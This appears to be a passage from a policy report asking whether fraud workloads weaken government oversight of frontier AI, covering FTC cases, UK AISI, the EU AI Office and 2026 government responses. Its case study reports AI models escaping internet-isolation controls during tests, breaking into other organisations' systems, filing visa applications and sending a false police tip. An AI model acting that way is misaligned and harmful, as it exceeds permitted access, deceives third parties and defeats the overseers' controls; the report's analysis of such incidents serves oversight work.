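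Agencies also lose skills when people leave. Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* reports that an earlier chief technologist, Erie Meyer, left within a year of joining, and quotes a former FTC official saying the agency had struggled for years to hire technologists. Nguyen's successor was Jake Denton, a former policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*. The FTC's website now lists Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer.

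The whole FTC has also shrunk, from the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in 2024 to 1,225 in 2025, by its own figures. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that he wanted about 1,100, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025). Congress then gave the agency 10 percent less money for 2026. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC asks for the money back and for 1,183 staff. These totals don't show how many technologists left. The SEC's change from accountants to lawyers suggests that this number may matter more than the total.

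### UK AISI's research on crime

UK AISI's criminal misuse team is much closer to frontier testing than any part of the FTC. Its colleagues at the institute test models for dangerous capabilities, so they could use a method it developed without having to bring it over from another agency.

To find out how much a new model would help a fraudster, such a team would first have to check whether a user could get around the safeguards that make the model refuse. It could then ask some volunteers to plan a mock scam with the model and others to plan one without it, and compare the results. Finally, it would have to judge whether the difference would matter to real criminals, who may already have good tools.

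Methods for getting round safeguards would probably transfer well from fraud to more dangerous subjects. A trick that gets a model to write a fraudulent email may also get it to answer a question about toxins, although developers often protect the more dangerous subject more strongly. Comparing people with and without access to the model would also be useful in both fields. The final judgement would transfer poorly because it depends on knowing how fraudsters work.

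Fraud is also easier to test realistically. Researchers can send a mock scam to people who have agreed to take part and count how many fall for it. They cannot let volunteers make a pathogen to see whether it works, so they must rely on partial measures such as written plans or harmless laboratory tasks. A team could become very good at fraud tests without learning how to choose these partial measures.

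UK AISI's history fits the counterargument less well than its present structure does. The government added the crime team to an existing institute, so at first skills would mostly have passed from frontier testing to crime research, whereas the counterargument requires the reverse. That may happen eventually, but no example has turned up of the crime team developing a method that its colleagues then used to test for more dangerous capabilities.

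### From competition law to online platforms

The European Commission is a clearer example of experience moving between fields, although the original field was competition law. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had years of direct experience enforcing EU competition law. The Act's main duties for very large platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X. It later opened others against companies including TikTok, AliExpress and Meta.

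Officials who enforce competition law and officials who regulate online platforms do much of the same work. Both have to demand internal documents from huge companies with good lawyers, notice what is missing, and write a case that will stand up in court. Knowing how a cartel fixes prices would help little in overseeing content moderation, so the useful experience was probably in running investigations.

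Christoph does not measure how much this experience contributed. The platform team also had more staff than the AI Office has, so either advantage could explain its speed. The early proceedings produced no fines in the first year, so they are better evidence that the Commission was willing to act than that it was effective, though Christoph thinks they led platforms to take the law more seriously.

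EU legislators also borrowed a procedure from competition law. In a competition case, a company can offer to change its behaviour, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case without finding that the company broke the law. The AI Act includes a similar procedure for developers whose models pose a systemic risk. The Commission therefore has a familiar way to settle with a frontier developer, even if none of its AI staff has worked on a competition case.

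The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules. The limits are 1 percent and €7.5 million for refusing to give information or access to a model. Experience from platform and competition cases would be most useful for document demands, because officials who understand investigations could write the first demands and judge whether the replies were complete.

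They would still need other people to evaluate the models, and Christoph says that few independent evaluators are qualified. He cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present size of its safety unit. Moving a dozen platform investigators into the unit would help it deal with uncooperative companies, but most of the shortage would remain.

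The Commission has also proposed making the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms. That could combine the two teams' knowledge, but it would also give the AI Office more work, some of which could involve scams.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC's legal authority over AI comes mainly from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency has used it in several ways:

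| Case | Legal theory | Whom it reached | What it could require of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-deletion orders | The company obtained or kept data unlawfully | Companies that had built models from the data | Delete a model, but only because of its data |
| Rite Aid | Unfair use of a faulty system | A user of AI | Little directly |
| DoNotPay | Deceptive claims about a product | A seller of an AI service | Have evidence for safety claims |
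| Rytr (set aside) | Giving others the means to deceive, and unfairness | A provider of an AI tool | Remove a feature whose main use is deception |

Between June 2021 and January 2025, the FTC required companies in five cases to delete models or algorithms trained on data they had wrongly obtained or kept. The cases involved the security-software company Avast, Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, the camera company Ring, the education company Edmodo, and Kurbo, a WeightWatchers app. The FTC reasoned that a company that deleted only the data would still benefit from having misused it, for example by keeping a model trained on users' recordings without their consent.

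Deletion would be a powerful remedy against a frontier developer. It would remove the model from use, provided nobody had copied it, and the developer would lose everything it had spent on training. But the order depends on how the company got its data, not on what the model can do. The FTC's orders would support deleting a harmless model trained without permission on children's recordings, but not a model that can break into hospital networks if it was trained entirely on lawful data.

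The orders may still help frontier oversight indirectly. A developer that fears losing a model has a reason to keep good records of its training data, and testers could use those records to find out what the model had learned about, say, dangerous chemicals. But the companies in these cases settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete their models. A frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake would be much more likely to fight such an order in court.

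The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a case about safety. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had led the company to accuse innocent people of shoplifting, and banned the company from using such technology. The harm came from a system that worked badly, which makes the case a better precedent for frontier oversight than a dispute over data. But Rite Aid was using the system on its own customers, and the FTC could identify people it had hurt, so the case would be more useful against a hospital that deployed a frontier model carelessly than against the model's developer.

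### The 2024 sweep against deceptive AI claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against businesses that promised passive income from online shops (Claims Journal, *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes*, 2024). *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that four of the five cases would be unremarkable without the connection to AI. Such cases return money to victims but add almost nothing to the law on frontier models, because a false promise of easy profits is illegal whether or not the seller mentions AI.

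The case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", is more useful. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as human lawyers, according to Ballard Spahr's *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the limits of its service.

Under this theory, a company needs evidence for the claims it makes about its product. The same reasoning could cover a frontier developer that falsely told customers it had thoroughly tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The FTC could then penalise the developer without a new AI law.

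But the duty to test applies only to a developer that makes such a claim. A developer that ran no tests and said nothing about testing would be safer from a deception case than one that ran a few and exaggerated the results. The theory could therefore discourage developers from publishing anything about safety. The safety plans published under California's SB 53 partly solve this problem, because they give regulators a statement to compare with what the developer did.

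Even then, the FTC would have to show that a false statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their decisions. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care whether the developer tested its knowledge of viruses. Large companies and hospitals might care more, because a dangerous model could expose them to lawsuits or cyberattacks.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

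The fifth case in the sweep was against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. One of its features produced customer reviews. Rytr had not published any false reviews itself, so the FTC needed a theory that made it responsible for what its subscribers might do. The Commission used two:

1. Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers. Under this long-established doctrine, a company that puts a tool for deception into other people's hands can break the law itself.
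2. Offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for their accuracy was unfair.

In December 2024 the Commission approved an order that banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Ferguson, who became chairman after the change of administration. In December 2025 the Commission voted 2–0 to set the whole order aside.

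The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why the new majority thought the first theory failed. It lists three situations in which courts or the Commission have accepted that theory:

- The company supplied deceptive marketing material, which sellers then used. The Commission found that Rytr had supplied only a tool, and that the original complaint gave no example of a false review that anyone had created and used.
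- The product was deceptive by its nature. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as helping a real customer draft a review.
- The company knew, or had reason to know, that a particular customer would use the product to break the law. Rytr's records showed that some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any illegal use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

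The majority rejected the unfairness theory. Under the law, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits to consumers or competition. The majority found no adequate evidence of injury and thought the original Commission had ignored the tool's benefits. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, paper and printers.

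The comparison to a pencil is somewhat unfair, because a pencil can't write 500 reviews at the press of a button. But the objection about evidence is strong. The Commission could have looked for the reviews online and shown that they were false, which would have made its case much harder to dismiss.

Law firms read the reversal as a change in which cases the FTC will pursue. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) says it rules out cases that depend mainly on speculation about what users will do. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the tool that could produce fake reviews to the people who publish them. This shift moves the FTC towards regulating only the use of AI, the approach Ball criticised.

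The reversal probably harmed frontier oversight less than these readings suggest, because the original order would have been a poor precedent for it. The 2024 complaint claimed that Rytr's review service had little or no legitimate use. No one could claim that about a frontier model, which millions of people use for ordinary work. At most, the order might have helped the FTC act against one harmful feature of a larger product.

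Even after the reversal, a company can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer is using its product to deceive people. A frontier developer that discovered a scam operation on its service and kept the account open would face a real legal risk. This doctrine could support a duty to act on evidence of misuse, one of the nine practices for frontier developers, but not a duty to look for dangerous capabilities before any customer has used them. It would also apply only if the customer's conduct violated consumer-protection law.

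### Injuries that have not happened

Fraud cases usually begin after someone has lost money, while frontier oversight is mainly meant to prevent the first disaster. Section 5 lets the FTC act earlier against practices that are "likely to cause" injury, but the risks that most worry frontier regulators may not be likely in the ordinary sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carried a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cost $50 billion. The expected loss would be $500 million, well above the nearly $318 million that the FTC returned to consumers in its 2025 financial year. But a court might well refuse to call a 1 percent chance likely, and the present Commission would probably not argue that it is. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will require evidence of harm before it calls a practice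 unfair.

Some of the FTC's powers don't depend on an injury or a false claim. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions and supply documents for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The agency used this power to examine investments and partnerships in generative AI, including deals by frontier developers. It has also adopted a resolution for a study of AI companions.

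A regulator could use the same kind of demand to ask developers what dangerous capabilities they had found and what they had done about them. Congress gave the FTC this power independently of any fraud case, but fraud cases give staff practice in writing demands that a company's lawyers can't easily evade. Studies of this kind are slow, and can't by themselves stop a model's release. The one on AI partnerships took about a year, during which a developer may release several models.

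### The companies that fraud cases reach

Few of the FTC's AI cases have involved a frontier developer. Sellers of online-shop schemes are small businesses that may disappear when the FTC sues, and DoNotPay settled for less than the yearly cost of one CAISI engineer. Such cases are poor preparation for a dispute with a company that can hire hundreds of lawyers and knows far more about its models than the government does.

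The FTC's other consumer cases are better preparation. It sued Amazon for allegedly using manipulative designs to enrol people in Prime, and Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It has also taken Meta to court over competition. Both companies develop AI models, and an agency learns from cases of this size how to obtain internal messages, question engineers and deal with delays. Europe's experience with platforms supports the same conclusion.

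An agency would learn much more about supervising a frontier developer from one long case against a large technology company than from a thousand cases against individual scammers, which would teach it about payments and fake identities. If a surge in fraud led the agency to concentrate on quick cases, as overloaded SEC offices tended to do, it would gain less experience useful for overseeing frontier AI.

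### Knowledge of fraud and knowledge of models

Fraud investigation and model evaluation have little in common beyond careful record-keeping. Fraud investigators follow money through chains of accounts, persuade frightened victims to testify and preserve evidence for court. To evaluate a model, someone has to design a task that reveals what the model can do, check that the answers weren't in its training data, and judge whether a failure reflects a real limit or a badly written question.

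Experience with AI products may help less with overseeing frontier AI than it seems to, even among technologists. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast AI built for one task with general-purpose AI. A lender's system for predicting defaults has a clear purpose, so an evaluator can test it on past loans whose outcomes are known, cover most of the situations in which it will be used, and expect another evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has far too many uses to cover, so evaluators test broad abilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores may be a poor guide to how the model performs in real work.

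DoNotPay's chatbot was closer to the lender's system, since a tester could compare its legal documents with those of human lawyers. An agency that learned to evaluate AI from such cases might be too confident about a frontier model that had passed a similar test. But the contrast with frontier models is less sharp for dangerous capabilities than for general usefulness. An evaluator can check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a particular program, because that question is fairly well defined.

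Wang and colleagues would draw a different lesson from the mismatch, because they recommend that governments regulate the uses and effects of AI rather than the technical features of models. They reason that the same model can be harmless in one setting and risky in another. If they are right, much of what consumer agencies already do suits general-purpose AI, and governments should rely on it more. This approach works better for scams and faulty legal advice than for a model that could help someone make a weapon, since a single such use might do too much harm for governments to wait until afterwards to act.

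Fraud agencies can also work with experts who have the knowledge they lack. An FTC lawyer who has learned to use a technologist's advice could probably learn to use a model tester's. The lawyer would run the investigation and the tester would explain the results. The testing body wouldn't have to build its own legal department, but it would still need enough testers.

### Precedents that depend on who runs the agency

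The Rytr order lasted almost exactly a year. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan required the FTC to review all its orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the Commission set the Rytr order aside as part of that review. The review could lead to other reversals. In June 2025, before the Rytr reversal, *Khan, ex-FTC officials say they left 'durable blueprint' for digital privacy enforcement* (Swift, 2025) reported that former officials expected their approach to privacy cases to last. Many of those cases relied on the FTC's power over unfair practices, which the current Commission uses more cautiously when a tool has legitimate uses.

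Cases about deceptive claims have survived much better, and appointees of both parties have been willing to punish companies that lie about their AI. The order that released Rytr cites the DoNotPay case as an example of enforcement the FTC will continue. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes Ferguson's FTC as promising a hands-off approach to AI governance while pursuing false claims about AI products, including Workado's claims about its tool for detecting AI-written text.

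The most durable precedent is therefore of fairly narrow use in frontier oversight. Regulators can use it to punish developers that misdescribe their own safety work. A new majority found it easiest to abandon the theories that could have reached further by holding a company responsible for what its tool allows others to do. A future majority could revive them, since no court rejected the case against Rytr. But a developer deciding now whether to pay for months of safety tests is unlikely to do so because of a theory that may change with the next election. A law that explicitly required the tests would be harder to undo, because new commissioners could neglect to enforce it but not repeal it.

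## Case study: government responses to the AI laboratory incidents of 2026

In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission's latest yearly total of fraud losses was the highest on record, and several AI laboratories disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems without permission. If fraud work weakens frontier oversight, the agencies that handle the most fraud should have responded to the incidents slowly or not at all, and agencies that handle none should have responded better.

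### The incidents

The most serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* lists similar break-ins by Anthropic's models, which hacked three organisations during tests, and by a Meta model. An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal.

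Developers found or reported some of these incidents late. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and the earliest break-in dated from April. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department in October about visa applications that one of its test models had submitted, one in May and 19 in August. Officials can't respond to an incident they haven't heard of, so their workload didn't cause all of the delay in 2026.

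The visa applications also show that frontier AI can be hard to separate from fraud. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that a White House task force called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent". As far as anyone has reported, nobody stood to gain from the applications, so they are not AI-enabled fraud in the usual sense, but a visa officer reading one of the forms could not have known that. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Accidents at AI laboratories can therefore add to the work of police and fraud investigators, as well as compete with it for attention.

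### What governments did

The table lists the main American responses.

| Response | Who acted | Do they handle fraud? | When | Reason given for delay or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to CAISI to stop publishing | White House officials | Not directly | June, before the Hugging Face attack | The government was still implementing the June order |
| $100 million a year for CAISI, later withdrawn | A member of the House Science Committee | Not mainly | June, before the attack | CAISI's needs were unclear, or a spending ceiling |
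| Inquiry into OpenAI | Senator Josh Hawley | The Senate legislates on it | September | None |
| Voluntary accord | President Trump and AI companies | The president oversees both | 29 September | He wanted the companies to police themselves |
| Demand that companies report incidents | The White House task force | One of its heads also runs the FTC | 9 October | None |
| Investigation of AI companies | FTC | Yes | Public on 30 September, document demands on 14 October | None |

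The instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments is the clearest case of weaker oversight, and a staff shortage doesn't explain it well. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop issuing them while the government implemented the order on frontier models. CAISI kept testing, which was most of the work, so keeping the results private freed very little time for fraud or anything else. Some officials saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who would control model testing. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

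The official reason for not publishing should have lapsed within two months, since the White House had finalised the order's voluntary testing scheme by the beginning of August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an AP story in La Nación. Some results may be worth keeping secret, since a report on how well a model attacks networks could help attackers. The scheme itself is also confidential, however, so outsiders can't tell what the government asks of developers or which developers have taken part.

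The proposal to give CAISI $100 million a year also came before the July attack. Representative Jay Obernolte offered it as an amendment to the $20 million bill that would write CAISI into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he withdrew it because it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a different reason. Its two sources said a procedural rule prevents such bills from giving an agency more than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for CAISI.

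Both accounts could be true if Obernolte knew the amendment could not pass and offered it to make a point. The ceiling fits the argument's third premise, that budgets do not grow fast enough, but fraud appears in neither account.

CAISI had political support for more funding. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the larger sum. The day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that CAISI could use more resources. In November, CAISI still received only $10 million a year, though it was probably too early to expect an increase, because Congress usually takes months to pass a spending law.

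The accord of 29 September came about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and AP reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, took a firmer line ten days after the accord and within about a day of Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department. It told all AI companies that they had a national-security obligation to report and remedy incidents. The response was quick, but an announcement takes much less work than an investigation, and Aydogan notes that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes a deadline that would fall in about February 2027.

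Other responses depended less on the companies' goodwill. Hawley's inquiry, which Axios reported in September, began about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The European Union used binding requests for information. Its AI Office, which has no fraud investigators, gained the power to fine developers only on 2 August, so the law explains any hesitation before then better than workload does. Australia's parliament held a hearing, which takes up only a little of the time legislators could spend on fraud and cannot by itself make a developer change its tests.

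Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had told Transformer, apparently before OpenAI's disclosure, that nothing might happen for a while, until something frightening created sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. The incidents did make the American government more active, as the theory of punctuated equilibrium would suggest, but this activity mostly bypassed CAISI. Trump gave the lead to a new task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, while CAISI had no permanent head.

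### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is the best test of the argument because it receives millions of fraud reports and has compulsory powers over AI developers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, cites reports that the agency had been investigating for months when it confirmed the probe on 30 September. A senior official told Reuters that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had been concerned about AI companies even before the Hugging Face attack.

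On 14 October, nearly three months after OpenAI's disclosure, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on 4 November that the FTC had not taken formal action against either company or announced a date for the testimony.

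There is a good case that this is the carry-over the counterargument predicts. The FTC did not need a new law or office to question frontier developers about their safety practices. It asked for marketing materials, which it could use to show that a company had made false claims about safety, much as it did in the DoNotPay case. Its questions about security incidents and safeguards resemble those in its older cases against companies that protected consumers' data poorly. According to Infobae, Reuters described the investigation as the first official American enforcement action over AI agents that had got out of control.

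The FTC's reversal of the Rytr order should also matter less here than it might seem to, because the present majority objected to holding a company responsible for what customers might do with its tool. But in the break-ins during tests, the customer was usually the developer or a company working for it. Ferguson's public comments fit this distinction. According to Infobae, he said that the logs showed the systems following instructions and that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause.

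The FTC's power over unfair practices depends on injury to consumers, but the known victims were mostly companies and public bodies. The FTC may find it easier to show that a developer deceived customers about its safeguards. If it can't show either consumer injury or deception, the law may not cover a break-in during a private test. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

Anthropic told potential investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. If the FTC secured such changes, a consumer-protection agency would have influenced how a developer builds a frontier model. But companies about to sell shares usually warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the statement is weak evidence that changes are likely.

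The opposite reading is that the FTC has taken on another large job while its staff is shrinking. Two weeks after it sent the demands, it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The companies had 45 days to answer, so their replies could arrive while the FTC was still reading documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also planned to send demands to more AI organisations. Only two commissioners voted on the pricing study, and one of them, Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

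The FTC sent out demands for two large inquiries within a month, which could mean that it had people to spare or that its leaders were taking on more than its staff could finish. In the SEC studies, investigations at busy offices took longer and were less likely to end in enforcement. So an AI investigation still open in 2028 with no charges or report would look much more like overload than one that ended in a settlement within a year.

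The FTC's AI investigation came on top of its existing fraud work, so it will probably take staff from fraud cases rather than lose staff to them. Even serious overload at the agency would therefore not necessarily support the argument that fraud weakens frontier oversight. If 20 people worked on the investigation (an invented number), that would be less than 2 percent of the FTC's staff in 2025, but the loss would be much greater if most of them came from its small group of technologists. Comparing the number of actions the FTC brings against fraudulent schemes over the next two years with its 2025 total would give a rough idea of whether fraud work had suffered.

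The investigation may also reflect politics as much as concern about frontier AI. Curi suggests that the government's focus on Anthropic confirms the company's warning of disproportionate scrutiny, and Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director in April partly because of hostility to Anthropic. But OpenAI received a similar demand for documents, and the FTC's spokesperson said people at other AI companies had to testify too. An agency with mixed motives can still uncover real faults, although other developers will learn less from a case that looks like punishment for a political dispute.

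The senior official said the inquiry also involved METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents. The FTC has little experience of evaluating frontier models, so METR's knowledge could help it a great deal. But outside evaluators may write less candid reports if each report could lead to a legal demand.

Eight state attorneys general, whose offices also handle consumer fraud, sued OpenAI on the same day the FTC acted. The suits, brought under consumer-protection laws, alleged that OpenAI had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. They are further evidence that fraud work does not stop an agency from confronting a frontier developer. They are weaker evidence of frontier oversight, because harm to children who use a chatbot is closer to an ordinary consumer case than a model breaking into computer networks is.

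### Rival explanations for weak oversight

Fraud is only one possible reason why the American response was weak. Each explanation makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud workload | Bodies that handle fraud do the least, or model testers move to fraud work | No clear example | The FTC and state attorneys general acted |
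| Political choice | Leaders limit oversight even when it would cost little | CAISI's unpublished results, the confidential scheme and the voluntary accord | The government blocked some models and demanded incident reports |
| Limited legal powers | Bodies with compulsory powers do more than bodies without them | The FTC could demand documents, but nobody has to follow CAISI's advice | Officials used existing export law against frontier models |
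| Difficulty in hiring | Testing falls short even when money is available | Kratsios described the problem to Congress | The White House removed a qualified director days after he started |
| Industry influence | Rules stay weak where companies object to them | The accord relies on companies to police themselves | OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI |

The fraud explanation fits the contrast between Britain and the United States especially poorly. UK AISI has a team that works on criminal misuse, including fraud, while there is no sign that CAISI works on fraud. Yet Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI also has far more money and staff, so the crime team is unlikely to be the reason for its success, but working on fraud evidently did not prevent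 the institute from doing useful frontier testing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's record supports the same conclusion. He is one of the few officials responsible for both financial crime and frontier AI, and in 2026 he had a presidential deadline for the plan against scam centres. He still took a leading part in the government's disputes over Anthropic's models, and Transformer reports that he pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access to them. Fraud may have taken some of his time, but it did not keep him out of the year's main decisions about frontier AI.

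Political choice explains what happened to CAISI better than any of the other reasons. White House officials removed its director, told it to take down an announcement about work with three developers, and stopped its public reports. None of these steps saved much money or freed staff for other work. Trump also cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June order and said he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

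Political choice can also lead to more intervention. The government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the model went offline, but its results had little influence on the decision. Senior officials were evidently willing to spend a lot of time on frontier AI, but they gave less weight to CAISI, the office set up to advise them on it. More staff or fewer scams would not have changed that.

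The use of export controls also shows that a lack of legal power can only partly explain weak oversight. Companies could ignore CAISI, which has no authority over developers, and the accord, which is voluntary. But the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, could block a model's release under existing law. A lack of legal power better explains the limits on regular inspections, access to test records and other routine oversight, because a ban is too drastic to use whenever officials need a document.

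Hiring is a real obstacle. Kratsios told the House committee that experts in model testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted CAISI to attract them for limited periods of government service. Still, Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and Burns had already agreed to lead the centre when the White House removed him. A shortage of testers may explain why CAISI examined fewer models than it could have, but it can't explain why the centre stopped publishing finished assessments.

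Better pay would not solve every technical problem either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Some of what looks like neglect in 2026 may have been uncertainty about how to test agents well.

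Industry influence is harder to assess because the companies and their allies wanted different things. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's role and asked policymakers to give it more money. This doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted strict oversight, because a developer may prefer a friendly testing centre to security agencies that can delay its products. The accord suited the companies that signed it, but Trump might have chosen self-policing without any pressure from them.

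None of the officials quoted in news coverage of these decisions blamed fraud work for a failure to act on frontier AI. They cited the June order, uncertainty about CAISI's needs, hiring difficulties and the danger of slowing innovation. This is fairly weak evidence that fraud work played no part, because an official may have mentioned it in a budget hearing or an internal memo that reporters didn't cover. Officials also have little reason to admit that they neglected one duty for another. At the FBI after 2001, the clearest evidence came from timesheets, and managers' public explanations would have been much less complete.

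### The limits of one year's record

Reported fraud losses were high throughout these events, so 2026 has no low-fraud period for comparison. The FTC might have sent its demands in August if it had received half as many fraud reports. Ferguson's concerns predated the Hugging Face attack, and no public record shows what his staff did between then and 14 October. If a fraud backlog delayed the FTC, it most likely did so in those weeks, which is also when such a delay would be hardest to distinguish from ordinary legal preparation.

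The White House removed Burns and stopped CAISI's reports before the July attack, so neither decision can be a response to it. These decisions are evidence of how the government treated frontier oversight before the incidents, while the accord and the FTC's demands are evidence of what it did under pressure. The same administration made all these choices, and a different president facing the same amount of fraud might have published CAISI's findings and asked Congress for the full $100 million in July.

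Much of what is known about the White House decisions comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been on the losing side of the dispute over CAISI. The public documents are more reliable but cover less. They show when an agency acted, but seldom who did the work or what those people would otherwise have been doing. A log of staff hours from the FTC's consumer-protection bureau for July to October 2026 would be better evidence than another year of news reports.
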